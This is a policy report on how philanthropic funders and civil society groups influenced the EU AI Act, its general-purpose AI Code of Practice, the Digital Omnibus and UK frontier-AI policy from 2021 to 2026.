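The European AI & Society Fund's *Who’s funding AI & Society work in Europe* (2023) shows how few donors this work depended on. The fund surveyed its grantees, researched the 41 funders they named and 17 more, and interviewed 11 European foundations and a programme manager at MacArthur. The survey left out groups the fund didn't support. It was also voluntary and had no set format, so the answers are hard to compare.

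Two-thirds of the grantees also received money directly from at least one of the fund's member foundations. They relied heavily on Open Society, Bosch and Luminate, especially for core funding. Many expected to cut back or stop their AI work if the fund didn't renew its grants, and several were worried about strategy reviews at the big foundations.

They had reason to worry, because Open Society cut its staff from a peak of 1,700 before 2021 to 500. In September 2025 it still had not decided which European programmes would continue, though it insisted that it had not abandoned the continent, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *George Soros’s Philanthropy Grapples With Limits to Its Power* (2025). The article doesn't establish how much AI groups lost. The pooled fund did find other money, raising €10 million in 18 months from 18 partners, including the Omidyars' AI Collaborative.

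The last part of the 2023 review is about newer technology fortunes. The fund wrote that a flood of Silicon Valley money into effective altruism had helped drive the debate about existential risk. It singled out the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks and coordinated the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The fund complained that the institute attended the same Brussels meetings as the fund's grantees, and that many policymakers would therefore take the institute's position for "the 'civil society view'".

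The fund also claimed that Elon Musk's foundation largely paid for the institute, but gave no figures. The institute's largest known gift was cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars, given in 2021 by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The fund's complaint about who speaks for civil society doesn't depend on the claim about Musk, but the fund competes with the institute for the attention of the same policymakers. The fund also named Omidyar Network and Luminate, one of its funders, as notable exceptions to the gulf between new technology donors and older European foundations.

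### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's proposal regulated AI by its intended use, which left a gap because a large language model has no single use. Council minutes that Schyns obtained show that the Commission at first saw no need to define general-purpose AI, because the law would regulate only high-risk uses.

The Future of Life Institute, one of the leading safety groups, raised objections early. Its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, published in August 2021, called for the law to cover future risks and better protect fundamental rights. The group began its campaign with a case of discrimination. According to a summary in *Literature note on Future of Life*, its example was the model GPT-3, which often linked Muslims with shootings and bombs.

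Three months later Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, added an article on general-purpose AI to the draft. It left the makers of these systems largely outside the law, the opposite of what the institute wanted, even though the timing suggests the institute had some influence. France, which took over the chair in 2022, proposed real duties for them. Google told the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden" to the providers of general-purpose AI, and Microsoft saw no need for a special section.

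Both camps opposed the companies. In October 2022 the Future of Life Institute published a letter in which ten civil society organisations asked for duties on the developers of general-purpose systems, arguing that a flaw in one model could spread to several hundred products built on it. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) names European Digital Rights, Access Now and Bits of Freedom among the ten. All three are digital rights groups, and Access Now has since received core funding from Luminate.

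In April 2023, researchers from the AI Now Institute, Mozilla and Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute published a brief with the same demand and more than fifty signatories. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* argued that the companies using a model can't repair all its harms, because the developer chose the data and the design. The researchers also wanted to stop developers from escaping responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.

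Safety money was therefore not the only reason the EU adopted rules on general-purpose models. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably did more than any grant. As late as February 2023, Schyns thought it highly likely that the EU would postpone the question, which would have been a win for the big technology companies.

The form of the rules looks more like a safety success. Amba Kak, who runs AI Now, wanted the law to treat general-purpose models as "high risk", according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. The Future Society, a think tank that works on advanced AI, had argued for tiers, with the heaviest duties on the most capable models. The final Act has two tiers. Article 53 sets documentation and copyright duties for all providers of general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source models. Article 55 also requires developers of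 models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this second tier by default if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The tiers clearly resemble the safety groups' proposals, but that doesn't prove that the groups caused the result.

### Open Philanthropy's European grants

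Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, also paid for policy work in Europe. Three of its grants or sets of grants are directly relevant:

- About $444,000 in March 2022 to a German think tank for AI policy analysis, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Stiftung Neue Verantwortung*.
- $461,069 in January 2025 to Training for Good, mainly for two cohorts of a seven-month fellowship that starts people on careers in technology policy, listed in Good Ventures' *Training for Good*.
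- $1,493,840 to the Talos Network, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy. Good Ventures notes that this followed earlier support in July 2024.

The three grants together come to about $2.4 million, and only the German one came before the Act passed. Open Philanthropy gave more than twice as much, $5.4 million, to a single AI governance programme at the University of Oxford. The three grants don't include all the safety money in Brussels, since the Future of Life Institute had large resources of its own, but they give little support to the idea that Open Philanthropy's grants bought the Act's rules on advanced models. The fellowships could matter more in the long run, because their graduates may be the officials who interpret those rules.

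### The dispute over the Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail to a Code of Practice, a voluntary manual that developers can follow to show they comply. Independent experts wrote the drafts, and nearly 1,000 participants commented on them. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, was one of the chairs. The hardest question was which systemic risks a developer must always assess, and the two camps' priorities competed directly over it.

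| Version | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Discrimination | Privacy and other rights risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Main list | Main list, if large-scale | Secondary |
| Second draft | Main list | Main list, if large-scale and illegal | "Additional" risks to consider |
| Third draft | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |
| Final Code | Compulsory, always systemic | Developer must consider it and decide whether it is systemic | Same as discrimination |

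The first draft came out in November 2024, and the argument about expected value arose again, now with legal consequences. The Center for Democracy and Technology thought the draft already favoured catastrophic risks too much. Its submission (CDT 2024) objected that the drafters had given weight to theoretical dangers because of their potential scale, and asked them to consider probability and severity explicitly.

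The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept discrimination on the main list but gave secondary status to other items, such as images of child sexual abuse. In March 2025 the third draft made discrimination optional too. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reported that one workshop participant had defended lighter requirements as a way to keep Europe from missing out on AI innovation.

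The drafters also had a legal argument. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and the Act ties those capabilities to the most advanced models. Helping a novice make a biological weapon may well be a risk specific to those models, but discrimination isn't obviously one, because weaker models can also reject job applicants because of their names.

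The critics replied that the same definition lists harm to fundamental rights, and that recital 110, which explains it, mentions bias. They also argued that a risk can be systemic because so many people use a model. The Act's lead negotiators made a similar point in a public letter to the Commission. The text supports both readings, but the drafters' version is hard to reconcile with a law that names fundamental rights, because it let a developer leave out risks to those rights without looking into them.

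The most detailed objection, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), came from a coalition that included 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19. The drafters had said they were building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The coalition answered that only one of those frameworks seriously addressed human rights and child abuse material. It also rejected the idea that the companies that build products on a model are responsible for its risks to rights, since much depends on how the developer trains the model.

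The Future Society and Pour Demain, another think tank that works on advanced AI, signed the letter too. Their signatures are evidence against reading the third draft as a victory of safety campaigners over rights campaigners. The documented pressure to weaken the Code came from industry and the US administration. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) describes companies threatening not to sign, lobbying by the administration, and privileged access for industry to meetings with the Commission.

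Safety funders may still have had an indirect effect. The four compulsory risks closely match those they have worried about for years, and the field they helped build influenced the companies' frameworks. This is an inference from resemblance, and nobody has shown that a safety funder asked for discrimination to be removed from the list.

### What the final Code requires

The final Code of July 2025 partly reversed the change. Under Measure 2.1 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer must list possible systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The examples it must draw on include non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. The developer then analyses each risk and decides whether it is systemic.

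Four risks always count, without that decision: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For these, Measure 4.1 also requires the developer to define measurable levels of risk based on what the model can do. For other risks, the developer may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. The separate list of four means that risks are still ranked, although Torchio and Goodgeri welcomed the end of the ranking.

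Rights groups face another problem, because a risk still counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. A developer could consider discrimination, conclude that weaker models discriminate just as much, and take it no further. The experts who drafted the chapter, which they wrote for about 5 to 15 companies, seem comfortable with this. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the Commission to make clear that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

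Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights but developers had also "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Some of those concessions hurt both camps. The final text dropped protections for whistleblowers, who could expose a biased model or a dangerous one, and developers don't have to give regulators a full report until they release a model.

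### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect, the Commission proposed to loosen them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part that amends the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The amendment's largest effect is to delay the rules for high-risk AI in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*. Fundamental rights impact assessments are tied to the high-risk rules, so they are delayed too. The amendment also gives companies more freedom to process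 sensitive personal data when they look for bias, and gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The accountability side fought the proposal. In its March 2026 briefing, the European AI & Society Fund conceded that EU technology law is complex and hard to comply with, but argued that the Omnibus cut protections without solving that problem. It feared that companies could use bias detection as a pretext for collecting data on people's religion or sexuality. It also opposed a plan to drop companies' duty to register a system in a public database when they decide that it isn't high-risk despite being on the high-risk list. The fund reported "early signs" that the campaign was working, because Parliament seemed likely to keep the registration duty, though with looser conditions.

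Campaigners did get one new ban, on AI systems designed to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. The fund attributed the political opening to a scandal over sexualised images from Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, so its grantees' work was at most part of the cause.

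The safety side doesn't seem to have mounted a comparable campaign, and it had less to lose. The duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus left them largely unchanged. The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. But Dutch families will have to wait until December 2027 for the Act to require that authorities check a welfare algorithm for its effect on their rights before using it.

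## Luminate, the Bletchley Park summit and UK AI policy

Britain still has no general AI law. In 2023 its government focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and hosted a summit about them. Luminate and many of its partners objected that this focus neglected people whom AI was already harming. Journalists also asked how much effective altruism had influenced the government's advisers.

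### How frontier AI became the priority

According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of UK AI policy, DeepMind's progress in London raised concerns about catastrophic risks from around 2012, but regulatory discussion at the time was about bias and discrimination. By 2022 the government had settled on a "pro-innovation" strategy, in which existing regulators would regulate particular uses of AI lightly and nobody would regulate the models themselves.

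ChatGPT came out that November. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, as Computer Weekly reported. The next month the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes a polite conversation about economic opportunities, after which Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the risks and why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also got them to agree to let the taskforce test their models before release.

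That declaration is one plausible way that AI safety funders influenced the prime minister. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that Open Philanthropy funded, published it that May. But the chief executives' signatures probably impressed Sunak more than the organiser did.

The promise of access turned out to be vague. Officials asked for the models' weights, the companies refused, and the officials dropped the request. They concluded that they had to stay on good terms with the companies because the arrangement was voluntary.

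In September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) named seven advisers, none of whom came from a trade union or a rights group. Three worked in national security, including the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The others were Yoshua Bengio, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the doctor Helen Stokes-Lampard and the investor Matt Clifford, who was Sunak's representative for the summit.

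### What the press found about the advisers

Politico published an investigation that September under the headline "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans". Just before the summit, Byline Times published another, *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), which drew on research by The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit.

The best-documented problem concerned Christiano. He was advising the taskforce while it partnered with the evaluations team of his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, which he had co-founded. He had also been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and was living with its director, Holden Karnofsky, when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, where Christiano then worked.

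The case against David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who helped the taskforce plan its research, is weaker. Byline Times reported that he had "personally received" about $2.3 million from effective altruist funders. In the underlying dossier, The Citizens (2023) listed $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy, $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $210,000 from two smaller funds, but didn't explain what the grants were for. Grants to a professor with a research group usually pay for students and computers, so "personally" is probably misleading.

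The Citizens profiled four people, and its complaints about the other two mostly concerned ties to industry. Bengio's institute had taken millions from Google, and DeepMind's co-founders had invested in Clifford's company. The taskforce's choice of partners is better evidence of the safety funders' reach. Open Philanthropy had funded four of the six outside groups in the progress report: the Alignment Research Center, Redwood Research, RAND and the Center for AI Safety. The other two were the security firm Trail of Bits and the Collective Intelligence Project, which was to develop tests of social effects. Heidy Khlaaf, who led Trail of Bits' part of the work, later became chief AI scientist at AI Now, which had criticized the summit.

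The government department responsible for the taskforce did not respond to Byline Times. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the taskforce unpaid, had already answered some similar questions from a House of Lords committee on 12 September. Baroness Harding pointed out that his board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Hogarth replied that he was only 11 weeks into the job and would appoint more advisers. He said Stokes-Lampard could speak for patients, and called the early focus on national security "a sequencing challenge". He also said he had reviewed each of his investments in AI companies with the department's top official and was selling those that created a conflict.

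The Citizens was itself connected to Luminate, which quoted The Citizens' director as one of "our partners" in a briefing two days after the article appeared. Neither the article nor the dossier mentions Luminate. The partnership doesn't make the findings wrong, but readers of an investigation into one set of donors might have wanted to know about it.

### Luminate's briefing

Luminate published *Addressing AI Safety immediately*, a briefing for journalists, on 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit. Its first demand was "frontline, not frontier", which meant putting civil society and citizens at the centre of the discussion and building human rights standards into the systems already in use. Luminate described frontier AI as models more powerful than those available, but the government's definition also covered models that matched the most capable ones at the time.

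To show how narrow the debate had become, Luminate cited a study by the research group Rootcause of 30,000 YouTube videos and 1,000 British and European press articles from May 2023. Companies were by far the most quoted sources. The 20 most quoted people or organisations included no civil society voices and only two women. The study is good evidence of who gets quoted, but it doesn't show whom ministers listened to, and it covers a single month in which the heads of AI companies were constantly in the news.

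The second demand was to start by enforcing data protection law, because companies train AI on personal data and use it to target people. Luminate was funding litigation against Meta's data practices at the time. It also wanted the government to withdraw its Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. Citing the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, it warned that weaker rules could end the free flow of data from the EU and cost British business more than £1 billion. In a YouGov poll that Luminate commissioned, 88 per cent of Britons thought it important that social media companies let users object to the processing of their data for targeting, though the question wasn't about the bill.

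Luminate then argued that generative AI would worsen the algorithms that keep people scrolling. It gave the example of Instagram, where time spent on short videos had risen by 24 per cent. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had credited the rise to AI recommendations, an older technology than generative AI. A better example was a test by the campaign group Eko, which used AI to make advertisements containing extreme hate speech. Meta accepted them, and Eko withdrew them before they ran. The test exposed a serious failure in Meta's checks, but it fell well short of supporting Luminate's conclusion that someone could derail elections "on an industrial scale".

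Luminate's partners mostly made the same argument about timing. Tanya O'Carroll of the legal group Foxglove added that the companies warning of a runaway train were "driving the train themselves". Naomi Hirst of Global Witness, which investigates corporate abuses, wanted the summit to lead to regulation of existing dangers.

### The election warnings after 2024

Luminate called protecting democracy "the first test case for AI safety". Nearly 65 major elections were due in 2024, in countries with more than a quarter of the world's people. Stephen King, then its chief executive, warned that AI-fuelled disinformation "could decide the future for us".

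The evidence from 2024 mostly went against the stronger version of this warning. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found 16 cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes that went viral during the British general election and 11 in the EU and French elections combined, but no sign that these had changed a result. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI in elections around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, and most of the rest would have been cheap to make without AI.

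Researchers can't easily see what circulates in private messages, and an unchanged election result doesn't mean that no harm occurred. The Turing researchers also worried about sexual deepfakes of politicians and about voters becoming unsure whether genuine material was real. Luminate's older concern about the platforms' algorithms may have been more justified. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The evidence for that decision remains disputed, but the allegations were mainly about how a candidate's videos spread rather than about AI fakes.

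### The open letter and the summit

More than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak two days before the summit. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, organised the letter with Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla, AI Now, and two groups that Luminate has supported, Access Now and Privacy International. They called the summit a "closed door event" and a missed opportunity. Their examples of harm were workers fired by algorithm, people profiled for loans by postcode, and discredited predictive policing. They also argued that tackling these problems would lay the foundations for managing future risks.

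The summit did include a few civil society representatives. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) told government leaders and company executives that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". She said larger models would need computing power and data that only a few companies controlled, which would entrench their dominance. She welcomed independent testing before release, but thought the companies' voluntary promises would stay fragile until lawmakers made them binding. Safety campaigners have since made much the same argument.

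The official record gives present harms more space than the critics had expected. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants disagreed about which risks should come first but noted that addressing frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" from addressing existing ones. They wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, and several raised election interference.

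The summit could in principle address both kinds of risk, but its main commitments were on the safety side: state-led testing of the next generation of models, and a scientific report on frontier AI under Bengio. On discrimination and disinformation, the summary mostly welcomes work that others were doing, such as the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

### From safety to security

The government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, whose remit ranged from bias and misinformation to loss of control. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three before their public launch, according to TIME. It often kept its results private. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, said the tests could find dangers but couldn't rule them out.

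In February 2025 the Labour government, which had replaced Sunak's the previous July, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Hogarth insisted that its focus had always been security. But Fortune (2025) pointed out that the institute had worked on how AI might reinforce social biases or manipulate public opinion, and had invited grant applications on those subjects. The sequence Hogarth described in 2023 had started with national security, and the institute never really got to bias.

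Safety funders had little obvious reason to want this change. It came days after the US vice president, JD Vance, attacked "hand-wringing about safety" at the Paris AI summit, and while the UK government was trying to attract AI investment. In a debate in March 2026, Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat peer, complained that ministers had moved from talking about safety to talking about growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

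The institute continued to work on loss of control after it was renamed. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Its backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and two philanthropies, Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. The fund combines public, corporate and philanthropic money, and this openly disclosed link between donors and the British state is more direct than any the 2023 investigations found about the taskforce.

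### The data bill and its successor

The data bill that Luminate opposed lapsed in May 2024 because Sunak called an election before Parliament had passed it, so campaigners can't claim much credit. Labour's replacement became law in June 2025 as the Data (Use and Access) Act.

Labour left out some of the old bill's changes but kept its looser rules on automated decisions, which matter a good deal for AI. The previous law allowed organisations to make important decisions about people by computer alone only in limited circumstances. They may now do so in most cases, provided they tell the person and let them challenge the decision and have a human review it. Stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. Luminate's economic warning has not come true so far, since the EU renewed its data-sharing decisions for Britain in December 2025.

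### UK AI law in late 2026

Labour promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but it still hasn't introduced the bill to do so. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) inquiry that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It identified ten gaps, including no legal power to get access to models, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a release. The committee also asked for a digital rights framework with protections and remedies, so its conclusions draw on both the accountability and safety camps.

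Andy Burnham, now prime minister, wants an international agreement first. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", under which humans would keep control of AI and independent experts would check developers' work.

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a national law on frontier AI and a legal duty to have models tested before release. He feared that British users would lose access to the best models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*. The government's position is not entirely consistent. In October it had proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly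 seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

Ministers have been more willing to legislate on some present harms. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, listed a ban on using AI to make intimate images without consent and a planned social media ban for under-16s. These measures protect people from particular abuses but give little help to a worker or benefit claimant facing an unfair algorithm.

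### Did safety money push rights aside?

The AI Now Institute argues that worries about existential risk "often eclipsed" the material harms of corporate AI in the policy fights of 2023, citing the Politico investigation. Some evidence from Britain supports this. Shortly before the summit, the government quietly dismissed eight independent advisers who had once been expected to scrutinise public bodies' use of algorithms, according to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. In February 2024 a Lords committee found that policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The peers wanted more attention to near-term risks, but also to economic opportunities, so their position only partly matched Luminate's.

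The timing weakens the larger claim that safety philanthropy displaced rights from UK policy. The light-touch strategy was in place by 2022, and ministers first introduced the data bill that July. Both came before ChatGPT and the taskforce. The government had already decided not to write a rights-based AI law, so safety advisers can't have talked it out of one.

Sunak also had his own reasons to choose frontier safety. Computer Weekly reported him saying that leading on safe AI would bring jobs and investment. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* described him as thinking about his legacy and perhaps about a later career in Silicon Valley. In 2025 he sought official advice on a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic (ACOBA, *Business appointment application*, 2025), though that doesn't prove what he wanted in 2023.

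The companies had more obvious leverage than the donors because they owned the models that the taskforce needed to test. Officials gave up on getting the model weights after the companies refused, and Reynolds still cites access as a reason not to legislate. The donors probably had the most influence over the supply of expertise. The government had one frontier AI researcher when it suddenly needed a team, and many of the people who knew how to test for catastrophic risks worked at groups that safety funders had supported for years. Accountability funders had no comparable pool of technical staff ready to join, which likely affected what the institute tested.

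The UK government hasn't given safety funders the laws many of them want. In December 2026, the safety donor Jaan Tallinn, who has invested in Anthropic, appeared on the same BBC programme as Reynolds. Tallinn called for a pause in AI training, but Reynolds wouldn't make even testing compulsory.
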